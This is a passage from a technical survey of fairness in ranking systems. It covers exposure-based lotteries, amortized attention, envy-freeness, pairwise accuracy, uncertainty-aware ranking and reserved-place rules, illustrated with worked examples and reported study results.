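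The linear program would not return this lottery between A A A A and B B B B for the pool of ten, because its expected utility is only 2.050. But no rule about the table of probabilities can exclude it. Suppose one list takes the first and third members of group A and the second and fourth of group B, each in the position that matches their rank in their own group, and a second list places the other four candidates from the original lottery in the same way. An even lottery between these two mixed lists gives every candidate the same probability of every position as the original lottery, so the exposures and expected utility are also the same. An employer who needs both groups in every list has to control how the table is divided into lists, as *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (2023) does for hiring and other settings where the law may apply to each list.

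Even when every list mixes the two groups, the way the table is divided affects the gap in exposure between them. The table for demographic parity also splits into A B A B and B A B A. The gap is .44 in each of those lists, compared with .30 in A B B A and B A A B. The two lotteries have the same expected utility, so the employer loses nothing by choosing the one with the smaller gap.

A smaller gap also makes the average more reliable when there are few draws. If ten employers each see one of two lists at random, there is an 11% chance that one list comes up at least eight times. When it comes up exactly eight times, the favored group gets 80% of the attention in the lottery between A A A A and B B B B, but 54% in the lottery between A B B A and B A A B.

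### Keeping accounts over a series of rankings

A website that shows many lists does not have to leave the balance to chance. If it alternates between A B B A and B A A B, the groups have exactly equal exposure after every second list. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply this idea to individuals. In each ranking j, candidate i receives a share $a_i^j$ of the total attention and has a share $r_i^j$ of the total relevance. A series of m rankings offers equity of amortized attention if, for every pair of candidates i and k,

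$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_i^j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_i^j} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_k^j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_k^j}$$

The method tracks the total attention each candidate has received and the total they have deserved. When a new query arrives, an integer program reorders the results to reduce the sum of the gaps between these totals across all candidates. For example, if two equally relevant people compete for one visible place, each deserves half of the attention. After the first list, one is half a unit ahead and the other half a unit behind, so the second list reverses their order.

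If every individual receives attention in proportion to relevance, so does every group. But the individual requirement lowers utility much more than the group requirement. In the pool of ten, even the weakest applicant, with a score of .40, would deserve 5.6% of the attention, equivalent to the last interview slot in one list out of three. Expected utility falls to 1.919, which is 16% below the sorted list and not far from the 20% loss under a completely random order. The loss is this large because the scores are close together, so attention in proportion to them is close to equal attention.

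Biega and colleagues therefore minimize unfairness while requiring each list to reach a set fraction of the quality of the list sorted by relevance. Singh and Joachims's program instead maximizes utility subject to a fairness constraint. Biega and colleagues' method guarantees a minimum quality for every list, but it doesn't limit how large the unfairness in the accounts can become.

Biega and colleagues ranked Airbnb apartments in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong by their review ratings, repeating each ranking 20,000 times. In one set of runs, they assumed that only the first place gets any attention. Under a plain sort, unfairness grew steadily. Without a minimum quality, their method brought unfairness close to zero once per cycle. Each cycle had as many rankings as there were apartments, which was 3,944 in Boston. With a minimum quality, unfairness in some runs began to grow steadily again,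 because the method considers only 100 candidates at a time and sometimes none of those that deserved promotion could move up without breaking the quality limit. In an artificial dataset whose scores fell exponentially, a minimum of 50% or more prevented any improvement over the plain sort when only the first place got attention.

Biega and colleagues also describe a variant, equality of attention, in which everyone deserves the same amount. They recommend it when the scores may be biased in ways nobody can correct, or when relevance doesn't apply, as on an information page that lists election candidates.

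Adding up attention over time can hide differences between people. In *What's in a Query*, Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that two candidates can have the same average attention when one gets a moderate amount in every search and the other gets a lot in a few searches and none in the rest. They also object to summing the gaps over all candidates, since a small total can include a few people with very large gaps. Their method instead reduces the largest gap. On data about 6,200 doctors from a review site, it cut the largest gap in average attention by 70%, compared with 28% for the method of Biega and colleagues, but it did worse on the summed gap. The largest gap is the more useful measure if individuals can complain, though neither measure is simply better.

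They also question whether attention always benefits the person who receives it. A doctor gains nothing from ranking first in a search for the worst doctors in town. In one of their artificial datasets, women receive attention in four of eight rankings, but all four are for negative queries. A measure that counts all attention as a benefit can make such a series of rankings look fairer than it is.

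### When the weights are wrong

These calculations depend on the position weights. With logarithmic weights, group B gets 36% of the attention in the ranking A A B B. If attention halves with each place, group B gets 20%. If the employer reads all four applications with equal care, the group gets 50%, and the exposure requirement becomes a requirement on the average number of places each group gets.

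Sapiezynski and colleagues criticize the usual logarithmic weights in particular. These fall so slowly that, in a list of 100, they assign more attention to the last eight results combined than to the first. They also have no adjustable parameter, so they are the same for a web search, where people look at a few results, and for a résumé search, where a recruiter may look at dozens.

Some lotteries avoid this problem. Under the even lottery between A B B A and B A A B, each group holds each position half of the time, so the expected exposures are equal for any weights. An employer who does not trust the weights can require this equal split by adding one linear equation per position to the program. The lottery in the table for the disparate treatment constraint may not satisfy that constraint under other weights, because its 92% and 8% were calculated from the logarithmic weights.

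This works only if attention depends on position alone. Heuss and colleagues consider lists in which it also depends on the neighboring results. For example, a paper with far more citations than the other search results may attract attention at any position. Earlier research had found that such outliers change how attention is distributed, but nobody had measured by how much. The exposure of every candidate in such a list is therefore unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether a lottery that includes the list is fair.

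Their method, FELIX, makes such lists rarer by taking advantage of the many ways to divide a table into lists. It divides the table once and keeps the lists without outliers. Then it adds the remaining lists back together into a smaller table and divides that again, so that an outlier may end up among papers more like itself. After a fixed number of rounds, it puts any remaining lists with outliers back into the lottery, because dropping them would change the exposures that the linear program calculated.

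Heuss and colleagues tested this on two sets of academic search queries, with lists of ten papers. 20 rounds reduced the probability of showing a list with an outlier from 39% to 20% on one set and from 30% to 12% on the other. Utility and measured fairness stayed the same. But the exposure remained unknown for up to a fifth of the lists.

The fairness scores in the same experiment are less encouraging. Heuss and colleagues added up the squared differences between each paper's expected exposure and the exposure it deserved. On the first set of queries, the total was 7.22 for a plain sort, 6.22 for FELIX and 6.29 for a random order, so FELIX was only slightly closer to proportional exposure than the random order. Its ranking quality was 0.279, compared with 0.249 for the random order and 0.370 for the sort. The total also does not show which papers are affected. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings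 with Expected Exposure* (2020), the source of the measure, notes that similar totals can arise when many documents are slightly off target or when a few are far off.

### Candidates who would rather trade places

Proportional exposure faces more basic objections even when the weights are correct. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, argue that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit instead of, say, merit squared. They also argue that candidates care more about results than about being seen. A job site could give men and women fair shares of exposure while showing men mostly to employers with high-paying jobs and women mostly to employers with low-paying ones.

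Their counterexample has two employers and two candidates, and only the first place gets any attention. The relevance of each candidate is as follows:

| | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | .8 | .5 | 1.3 |
| Candidate 2 | .3 | .4 | .7 |

Proportional exposure divides the two first places so that candidate 1 gets a total of 1.3 and candidate 2 gets .7. The best such division for the employers puts candidate 1 first for employer 1 every time and for employer 2 30% of the time, with candidate 2 first for employer 2 the other 70%. Saito and Joachims measure the impact on a candidate by multiplying exposure to each employer by relevance to that employer and adding the results. Candidate 2 has an impact of .7 × .4 = .28, but would have 1 × .3 + .3 × .4 = .42 with candidate 1's places, and so would rather trade. A random order would also be better for candidate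 2, with an impact of .35.

A ranking policy is envy-free if no candidate would gain from such a trade. Saito and Joachims prove that proportional exposure can be far from envy-free. They construct markets with n employers and n candidates in which one candidate's envy grows in proportion to n. With 100 of each, that candidate would do at least 50 times better with someone else's places and has at most 4% of the impact that a random order would give. These are worst cases, and they rely on one candidate being much less relevant than others to every employer.

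Their alternative is to maximize the product of all candidates' impacts, which economists call Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any candidate has no impact, so maximizing it gives every candidate some impact. In the example, this method always shows candidate 1 to employer 1 and candidate 2 to employer 2, which gives them impacts of .8 and .4. Neither candidate would trade positions with the other, and both do better than under a random order. The employers' total utility is 1.20, compared with 1.23 for proportional exposure and 1.30 for sorting by relevance.

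If only the first place counts, this method guarantees rankings that are envy-free in expectation and leave no candidate worse off than a random order would. For longer lists, the guarantee is approximate and requires that every candidate have at least K + 1 others whose relevance to every employer is almost the same as theirs. The number of candidates must also not outgrow the number of employers. The remaining envy is then on the order of the largest of these small differences in relevance. A large job site might meet these conditions for a list of ten, but a small pool with varied applicants would not.

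In simulations with 100 users and 50 items of very unequal popularity, proportional exposure left up to 40% of the items more than 10% worse off than a random order would. The Nash method left almost none that much worse off, but it reduced users' utility, more so as popularity became more unequal. Saito and Joachims therefore add a parameter, α, which gives candidates with more merit more influence on the product. With α = 1, envy was over 40% lower than under proportional exposure, and utility was at most about 4% lower. On a real dataset of web page labels, however, the same setting produced more envy than proportional exposure did.

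The idea also extends to markets where both sides receive recommendations, such as dating sites. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) shows that a policy without envy on either side always exists, but that maximizing total utility may not produce it.

The Nash method depends on employers wanting different people. With a single employer, each candidate's relevance is one fixed number, so a candidate would gain by trading exposure with anyone who has more of it. The only envy-free policy is therefore to give everyone equal exposure. In the pool of ten, this means a random order, which loses 20% of the utility. Setting α = 1 avoids this, but with one employer it makes exposure proportional to score, which is the rule Saito and Joachims set out to replace.

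## Requiring that rank follow merit equally well in every group

Limits on group numbers and exposure rules set how much each group should get. Another kind of requirement leaves those amounts open and compares how mistakes in the ranking affect each group. A ranking makes a mistake when it places a worse candidate above a better one, and it is unfair if one group suffers more from such mistakes than another. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* considers this approach most relevant where people care more about how candidates are treated relative to one another than about how many places a group gets.

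If the scores in the pool of ten equal merit, the sorted list A A A B contains no mistakes, so it meets any requirement of this kind. The requirement has an effect only when scores are wrong or uncertain, and checking it takes better evidence of merit than the scores themselves.

### Comparing pairs of candidates

Pairwise accuracy is the probability that a ranking places the better of two candidates higher. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, proposed that this probability should be the same whichever group the better candidate belongs to. They studied recommendations, where the better item is the one a user clicks. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, extended the idea to any measure of merit. For a pair with one candidate from each group, they define

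$$A_{B>A} = P(\text{B's candidate ranks higher} \mid \text{B's candidate is better})$$

and $A_{A>B}$ in the same way, and require the two to be equal.

It matters which pairs are counted. Beutel and colleagues give an example with two searches, each returning three items from group A and three from group B. The user clicks A1 in the first search and B1 in the second.

| Clicked item | Ranking | All items it beats | In its own group | In the other group |
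|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 A3 B1 A1 B2 B3 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| B1 | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Overall pairwise accuracy is 40% for both groups, yet group A has five of the six top-three places across the two searches. In the second search, every item from group A ranks above the item from group B that the user wanted. Beutel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups. They also compare only clicked items that users engaged with equally after the click, so that a misleading headline doesn't count as merit.

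A ranking can be equally accurate for every group and still have an unfair top K. Suppose the true order of merit is B1, A1, A2, B2, and the ranking is A1, B1, B2, A2. Group B has the better candidate in two of the four cross-group pairs, and the ranking orders one of those two correctly. The same is true for group A, so accuracy is 50% for both. But if there is only one interview, A1 gets it although B1 is better. The mistake in group B's favor, placing B2 above A2, does not affect who gets the interview.

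Fabris, Silvello and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure*, object that the usual measures give mistakes the same weight at every rank. They interpret pairwise fairness as a measure of how dissatisfied candidates are when they see someone less relevant ranked above them, and weight each mistake by the visibility of the person who benefits. With logarithmic weights, B1's complaint in this example counts 1 and A2's counts .5. Setting the weights to zero below position K would make this a measure for shortlists.

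Fabris and colleagues also criticize how Beutel and colleagues turn counts into rates. Suppose the true order is A1 B1 A2 A3 and a ranking swaps A1 and A2. This creates one mistake against each group, and the pattern of groups stays A B A A. But of the three pairs with one candidate from each group, group A's candidate is better in one and group B's in two, so the error rates are 100% for group A and 50% for group B. These rates make the ranking appear to strongly favor group B. The measures also ignore ties in relevance, so they would not detect a system that broke every tie in favor of one group.

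Beutel and colleagues prove that pairwise fairness makes the expected position of a clicked item the same in both groups. An employer who interviews only the top few candidates needs a stronger guarantee. Two good candidates in positions 1 and 9 have the same average position as two in positions 4 and 6, but if the employer interviews only the top three, the candidate in position 1 is the only one of the four who gets an interview.

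A model's predictions can be correct on average in each group and still violate pairwise fairness. Beutel and colleagues consider a model that gives every item its group's average click rate. Items from the group with the higher average always rank first, so pairwise accuracy across groups is 100% for that group and 0% for the other.

### Equal accuracy can mean equally bad

A random order satisfies pairwise fairness perfectly because it ranks half of the pairs correctly for every group. Training a model to equalize accuracy can therefore make the ranking worse for everyone. Narasimhan and colleagues saw this in a simulation in which about a tenth of the candidates belonged to a minority. They trained one model for accuracy alone, a second for accuracy under the constraint that accuracies be nearly equal within and across groups, and a third to maximize the lowest accuracies.

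| Better candidate, worse candidate | Accuracy alone | Equal accuracies | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, majority | .941 | .743 | .881 |
| Majority, minority | .980 | .769 | .930 |
| Minority, majority | .705 | .779 | .897 |
| Minority, minority | .894 | .797 | .935 |

The equality constraint raised the lowest accuracy by .07 and lowered every other accuracy by more than .07. Maximizing the lowest accuracy instead raised it by .19. Overall accuracy was .92 without any fairness goal, .89 when the lowest accuracy was maximized, and .75 under the equality constraint. An employer who wants good minority candidates to rank higher should therefore consider setting a minimum accuracy for each group before considering a requirement of equal accuracy.

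The constraint does not always lower accuracy. In a search for experts in a mailing list archive, the unconstrained model treated gender as a strong sign of expertise. It ranked female experts above male non-experts 99% of the time, but male experts above female non-experts only 3% of the time. Constrained training reduced this gap from 96 to 10 percentage points and slightly raised overall accuracy on new data, from 0.53 to 0.54.

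Narasimhan and colleagues restate a theorem that applies to this kind of training. Under certain assumptions, including a convex set of possible models, the procedure produces a probability distribution over models that approximately satisfies the constraints in expectation. The guarantee covers fairness as well as convergence, but only for accuracy averaged over all pairs, so it does not protect the top K of any single list.

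The strongest practical evidence comes from Beutel and colleagues at Google, who tested a large recommender system already in use. For a small fraction of searches, they showed two randomly chosen relevant items in positions two and three, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. The random order removes position bias. They compared a sensitive subgroup, about 0.2% of all items, with the rest. In pairs with one item from each group, accuracy was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from outside the subgroup.

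They then trained the model with a penalty for such differences, which cut the advantage to 2.6%, partly by lowering accuracy for the other items. The gap within groups, which the penalty did not target, rose from 14.9% to 16.7%. User engagement was unchanged in most live tests, but the subgroup is so small that even a large effect on its items would hardly change the total. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee pairwise fairness.

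### Giving uncertain candidates a chance

Pairwise measures assume that the better candidate in each pair is known, but an employer has only grades, test results and references to go on. Singh, Kempe and Joachims, in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), argue that sorting by a score is unfair mainly because it ignores uncertainty about merit. If one applicant has a grade average of 3.9 and another 3.8, the first may well be better, but the evidence is too weak to justify always ranking them higher.

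Their method starts from a probability distribution over everyone's merit, given the available evidence. If $P_{ij}$ is again the probability that a lottery places candidate i in position j, the lottery is φ-fair when, for every candidate i and every k,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \;\ge\; \varphi \cdot P(\text{candidate } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ best})$$

The parameter φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, an applicant who has a 30% chance of being among the four best must be ranked in the top four at least 15% of the time. With φ = 1, the minimum is 30%.

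Suppose two applicants with scores of .80 and .75 compete for one interview, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of .05. The first applicant has a 76% chance of being the better one, so a fully fair lottery gives them the interview 76% of the time. The expected merit of the person interviewed is then 1.5% lower than if the employer always chose the first applicant. If the standard deviation is only .01, the first applicant is almost certainly better, and always choosing them is almost fully fair. Exposure in proportion to score would give the first applicant 52% in both cases, because it does not depend on how reliable the scores are.

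An algorithm can produce a fully fair, or 1-fair, ranking through Thompson sampling, which draws a merit value for each candidate from the distribution and sorts by these values. The lottery is 1-fair because each candidate gets each position exactly as often as they would deserve it under the distribution. Singh and colleagues also prove that all 1-fair lotteries have the same expected utility, so no other 1-fair algorithm can do better on utility.

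Two methods work for a lower φ. The first uses the random ranking with probability φ and otherwise sorts by expected merit. This is φ-fair, and utility falls linearly as φ rises. The second maximizes utility directly by adding the φ-fairness condition to a linear program like the one used for exposure. It is practical for several hundred candidates and can achieve higher utility than the first.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with three candidates for two equally valuable places. One certainly has merit 1, and each of the others has merit 0 or 1 with equal probability. Ties are broken at random. Always choosing the certain candidate and drawing lots for the other place gives the highest expected utility, 1.5. Full fairness lowers it to 1.46, because all three candidates may have merit 1, and the certain candidate then sometimes loses the tie. The linear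 program can reach φ = 12/13 without lowering expected utility, while mixing at that level causes most of the loss that full fairness does.

The linear program needs each candidate's probability of being among the k best, which usually has to be estimated by simulation. If every estimate for n candidates is within ε of the true value, a corrected version of the program is still φ/(1+nε)-fair, and its utility is at least 1/(1+nε) of the best possible. For ten applicants and an error of .001, the losses in fairness and utility are each at most about 1%. Keeping all the errors that small with 90% confidence takes about three million simulated draws, according to the paper's formula.

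This holds only in expectation. When a coin toss decides between two equally promising people, one of them still gets nothing. Singh and colleagues accept this but argue that the usual alternative is worse. They consider choosing an applicant with an average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 to be essentially random too, with the main advantage that it is easy to defend. They also note that with only one draw, an outsider can hardly verify that the employer really held a lottery.

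### What the lottery costs

Singh and colleagues tested the method on movie ratings, with merit defined as a movie's average rating among all users. They ranked 40 movies at a time and, to create uncertainty, used only a tenth of the ratings. Full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme variants. They add that the industry would consider a 2% drop substantial.

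They also built a paper recommender for KDD 2020, a data mining conference. It gave 213 users papers sorted by estimated relevance and 248 users rankings from the fair lottery. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations, and no difference in engagement was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that fairness didn't make the recommender less useful, because users with the lottery read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars on average, and the experiment was too small to show whether these differences were due to chance. The uncertainty was also partly assumed, since the researchers set it so that every paper was likely to be highly relevant to at least one user.

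Utility can fall much more when one group's merit is harder to judge. In an example from the full paper, a job portal recommends one person. One majority candidate is certain to have merit 1. One of 100 minority candidates has slightly more merit, but the portal has no information about which one, and everyone else has merit 0. Because the majority candidate is never the best, a 1-fair portal must pick a minority candidate at random, which lowers its expected utility by about 99%. Singh and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the portal now has a strong incentive to find out which minority candidate is best, but that doesn't help an employer who must hire before the information is available.

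The definition also depends only on who is better, not by how much. A funding agency choosing between a solid project and one with a 1% chance of a breakthrough could pick the riskier project at most 1% of the time, however valuable the breakthrough. Singh and colleagues reply that an agency that wants breakthroughs should define merit as the chance of producing one.

### When scores are less informative about one group

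*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) addresses unequal information at the level of groups. It describes a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants, whose staff read files in ranked order until the places are full. A model has detailed information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest 1%. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them 10%. These probabilities are correct on average, so the expected number of qualified minority applicants is 200. But the staff fill every place from the majority's top 1,000 without reading any minority applicant's file.

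Their requirement, equal-opportunity ranking, is that each prefix should contain the same fraction of each group's qualified candidates. Let $R_A$ be the sum of the probabilities in group A, which is the number of qualified candidates expected there, and let $R_A(k)$ be the same sum over the members of A in the first k places. A ranking is δ-fair if, for every k,

$$\left|\frac{R_A(k)}{R_A}-\frac{R_B(k)}{R_B}\right| \;\le\; \delta$$

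A random order meets this requirement on average, but it wastes the reviewers' time. Rastogi and Joachims's algorithm sorts each group by probability, then repeatedly compares the candidates at the front of the two groups and adds whichever one leaves the smaller gap, so the order within each group does not change.

The paper's example is a medical trial. Group A has 17 patients with detailed test results, and group B has eight patients without them. Each group is expected to contain four eligible patients. The highest probabilities of eligibility are .9, .9, .8 and .7 in group A and .6 and .6 in group B. The algorithm first picks a patient from B, because this leaves a gap between the groups of .6/4 instead of .9/4, and then picks from A, B and A.

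| Rule | Top four | Eligible patients expected | Gap at position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | A A A A | 3.3 | .83 |
| FA\*IR | A B A A | 3.2 | .50 |
| Equal exposure over all 25 positions | lottery, mostly B | – | .58 |
| Thompson sampling | lottery | – | .29 |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | B A B A | 3.0 | .15 |

FA\*IR does badly here because its target depends on group size and group B is smaller. A higher target would give group B two places, but someone would first have to notice that group B's eight patients include as many eligible people as group A's 17. The exposure result depends on counting attention over the full ranking, because the smaller group then needs the best positions to reach the same total. If only the top four positions counted, an even lottery between A B B A and B A A B would satisfy the exposure rule and have the same gap of .15 at position four.

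If each score in the pool of ten is the probability that an applicant is qualified, the algorithm returns A B A B. The gap at position four is .01, compared with .44 for the sorted list.

Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap never exceeds the average of two ratios, one for each group. Each ratio is the group's highest single probability divided by its expected number of qualified candidates. In the medical example this limit is .19. It applies to every prefix of every list, without any lottery. The limit is loose when a group has few promising members. If group B's expected number of eligible patients were only one, and its top candidate had a probability of .6, the limit would be .41.

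They also prove an approximation guarantee for the number of qualified candidates found. In the medical example, it means that no other four patients with an equally small gap could include more than .24 additional eligible patients in expectation, though in fact no better choice exists. The guarantee compares the list only with equally fair ones, so it does not limit how much the fairness requirement itself can reduce the number of qualified candidates found. To fill the 500 college places with equal fractions of qualified applicants from both groups, the staff would have to read about 1,300 files instead of about 560.

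In simulations with about 30 candidates in each group and very unequal uncertainty, Rastogi and Joachims added up the gaps at all positions. The total was 1.07 for their method, 9.23 for the exposure rule, 11.77 for Thompson sampling, 13.33 for FA\*IR and 15.41 for the sorted list. Their algorithm minimizes this gap at each step, so it was bound to do well on this measure. The loss in ranking quality is more informative. The method kept 86% of the sorted list's advantage over a random order, and over 99% when the model's uncertainty was low for both groups.

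Rastogi and Joachims used US census data to test whether estimated probabilities are good enough. They trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, ranked them by its estimates, and checked the result against actual incomes. Their method kept the gap close to zero, both for two racial groups in Alabama and for four groups in New York, while the other methods tested did not. They did not test FA\*IR or the exposure rule, which were too slow for lists of up to about 20,000 people.

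### Where the evidence of merit comes from

All of these requirements assume that some estimate of merit is correct. If interviewers consistently underrate group B, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly has equal pairwise accuracy in both groups. A lottery based on the same ratings gives members of group B too small a chance, and equal-opportunity ranking underestimates how many of them are qualified.

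The random pairs used by Beutel and colleagues remove the effect of position from clicks, but not the effect of users' own prejudices. Users clicked the subgroup's items less often than others at nearly every level of engagement, and the experiment cannot show why. Narasimhan and colleagues worry that raters may judge one group more reliably than another, as when sports experts rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking shows. They suggest comparing only within-group accuracy when comparisons across groups are unreliable. This avoids the bad data but still allows a ranking that puts one whole group below the other. They also offer a version that ignores merit and requires each group's candidate to rank higher in half of the cross-group pairs.

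Singh and colleagues agree that their method moves the difficult decisions into the distribution of merit, and argue that those decisions belong there. Suppose an admissions officer thinks that wealthy applicants have higher test scores because they had tutors. Singh and colleagues would have the officer state how merit is distributed for a given score and level of wealth, rather than subtract points from wealthy applicants' scores, so that others can examine and dispute the assumption. This makes a bias easier to find, but a ranking based on a biased distribution still passes the test. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) instead uses uncertainty to correct for historical bias in the data and the model with less loss of utility.

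Rastogi and Joachims assume that the probabilities are calibrated in each group, meaning that 60% of the candidates given a probability of .6 are qualified. They also assume that human reviewers recognize qualified candidates without error or bias, and leave relaxing both assumptions to future work. They expect their method to improve the estimates over time, because it sends more candidates from the less familiar group to reviewers, whose decisions become new training data. This improvement depends on the assumption about reviewers, because if they underrate group B, the model learns their bias from a larger sample.

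## Why the requirements conflict and how to choose among them

Two people can disagree about whether A A B B is a fair shortlist because they disagree about what the scores measure, what benefit the list distributes, or whether the claim to that benefit belongs to a group or a person.

It matters which good a ranking should distribute fairly, because the ranking A A B B gives group B half of the places but only 36% of the attention. Neither share is relevant if candidates are owed only a correct assessment. Even researchers who agree to measure exposure disagree about how much position counts and whether merit should enter the calculation, as Zehlike and colleagues note in their survey.

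Fairness to groups can conflict with fairness to individuals, as Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also note. In the ranking A A B B, the third applicant from group A has a score of .85 but loses an interview to someone with .75. The group A applicant has a good complaint only if the scores measure what they appear to measure, so it makes sense to first settle what they measure.

### Beliefs about scores

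Zehlike and colleagues take their account of such beliefs from Friedler and colleagues, who separate a person's true qualities, the measurements of those qualities, and the decision. For a college, the true qualities might be intelligence and grit, the measurements might be test scores and grades, and the decision might be an applicant's position in the ranking. Nobody can observe the true qualities directly, so anyone who ranks people has to make an assumption about how well the measurements reflect them, and nobody can check that assumption.

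The survey describes two extreme assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that measurements are close to the truth for everyone. The second, "we are all equal", is that any difference between the groups' distributions comes from a biased or faulty measurement process. In 2015, the average score on the math section of the SAT, a US college admission test, was 598 for Asian test-takers, 534 for white, 457 for Latino and 428 for Black test-takers. Under the first assumption, these gaps reflect real differences in preparation, while under the second, the groups have equal potential and the gaps result from unequal schools and a flawed test.

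A person's view of equal opportunity then determines what should follow. The survey distinguishes three main views:

- Formal equality of opportunity means that the most qualified candidate wins and that irrelevant facts, such as family connections, do not count. Developers often implement it by hiding group membership from the algorithm.
- Formal-plus equality of opportunity adds that the test itself must not be skewed. If some students can afford test preparation and others cannot, the SAT overestimates the potential of the first and underestimates that of the second.
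- Substantive equality of opportunity looks beyond the current competition to people's chances over a lifetime. One version compares people only with others in similar circumstances, for example by ranking each group separately and taking the best from each.

The last method produces the same shortlist as a rule that selects two people from each group, so such a rule can have two different justifications. An employer may think that the scores understate group B's merit. In that case, the rule should improve the quality of the people selected, and the employer could check this against their later performance. Or the employer may accept the scores but want to make up for earlier disadvantage. In that case, a small loss of utility is expected and is not evidence against the rule.

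Papers often leave unclear which view of equal opportunity a method follows. Zehlike and colleagues found that many methods combine fairness and utility in one objective and so lose any clear link to a single view.

### One rule, two verdicts

In the pool of ten, requiring two applicants from each group lowers utility by about 2% if the scores are accurate. Suppose instead that group B's applicants are scored at 0.8 times their true merit. Then B's two best applicants, who scored .80 and .75, have true merits of 1.0 and .94. These two and the A applicants with .95 and .90 are the four best in the pool, and they are the four the rule selects.

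| List | Utility if scores are accurate | Utility if B's scores are 0.8 of true merit |
|---|---|---|
| A A A B (sorted by score) | 2.287 | 2.374 |
| A A B B (two from each group) | 2.241 | 2.422 |
| A B A B (also one B in the first two) | 2.228 | 2.435 |
| B A B A | 2.162 | 2.456 |

The rule now raises utility by 2.0%, and the stricter rule for prefixes raises it by 2.6%. The two conclusions come from the same ten scores, so studying the scores alone cannot decide between them. Requiring two from each group leaves utility unchanged when the recorded scores are about 89% of true merit.

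If the scores are biased, the complaint of the A applicant with .85 also changes, because this applicant lost to someone with a merit of .94. The group rule has then produced the result that fairness between individuals requires.

Later performance is better evidence, but it can mislead too. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes two university departments that each interview one minority and one majority candidate a year. Each candidate's merit is 1, 5, 9 or 13 with equal probability. The first department hires the minority candidate only if their merit is more than twice the majority candidate's, and the second only if it is more than three times as high. The second department is more biased and sets a higher bar, yet its minority hires have an average merit of 9, compared with 10 in the first.

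### When a reserved place improves a shortlist

The pool of ten is a single case with convenient numbers, but Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when a reserved place helps in general. They studied the Rooney Rule, a policy the US National Football League adopted in 2002 that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. The usual objection is that an all-majority shortlist may contain the strongest candidates even if the selection was somewhat biased, so the rule would bring in a weaker one.

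In one model, a committee picks K finalists from a large pool. Both groups draw their merit from the same distribution, but the committee divides every minority candidate's merit by a fixed number. Merit follows a power law: a candidate has merit of at least t with probability $t^{-\gamma}$, where γ is greater than 1. This suits fields where a few people far outperform the rest, such as science measured by citations. If γ is 2, one candidate in a hundred has at least ten times the minimum merit.

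The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. Let z be the expected merit of the best majority candidate, and let r be the number of minority candidates for each majority candidate. In a large pool, the second-best majority candidate has an expected merit of (1 − 1/γ)z, and the best minority candidate has $r^{1/\gamma}z$. The rule replaces the former with the latter, so it raises expected merit if

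$$r > \left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, the threshold is one minority candidate for every four majority candidates. If there are fewer, the rule lowers expected merit even under the worst possible bias. With γ close to 1, when the best candidates stand out most, even a tiny minority meets the threshold.

The condition is harder to meet when bias is milder. The rule changes a shortlist only when it would otherwise include no minority candidate, and under mild bias that happens mostly when the best minority candidate really is weaker. For γ = 2 and groups of equal size, the paper's formula implies that reserving one of two finalist places helps only if the committee values minority candidates at less than about 54% of their true merit. With 30 minority candidates for every 100 majority candidates, the threshold is about 11%.

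The rule is easier to justify when there are more places, because the finalist it displaces is weaker. With four places and equal groups, the threshold rises from 54% to about 77%. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule helps with K finalists, it also helps with K + 1, as long as K is small compared with the pool.

The effect of the rule depends as much on how merit is distributed as on the size of the bias. If merit has an upper limit, the groups are equally large and there are two finalists, the rule raises expected merit in any sufficiently large pool, however small the bias. So many majority candidates are then close to the limit that even a slight bias gives both places to the majority, although the best minority candidate tends to be better than the second-best majority candidate. An employer therefore has a stronger case for the rule when many applicants could do the job about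 equally well than when looking for a rare, exceptional candidate.

### From one reserved place to a target share

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends this model to rankings. It derives the limits in count constraints from an assumption about bias, whereas most researchers who study these constraints take the limits as given and look for a fast algorithm.

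They first prove that some set of minimum numbers, one for each prefix, always recovers the ranking with the highest true utility. These minimums are the numbers of people from each group in each prefix of that ranking. Multiplying a group's scores by the same factor does not change the order within the group, so filling each group's places by highest recorded score puts the right people in them. But an employer would need to know everyone's true merit to find these minimums, and would then have no need for them.

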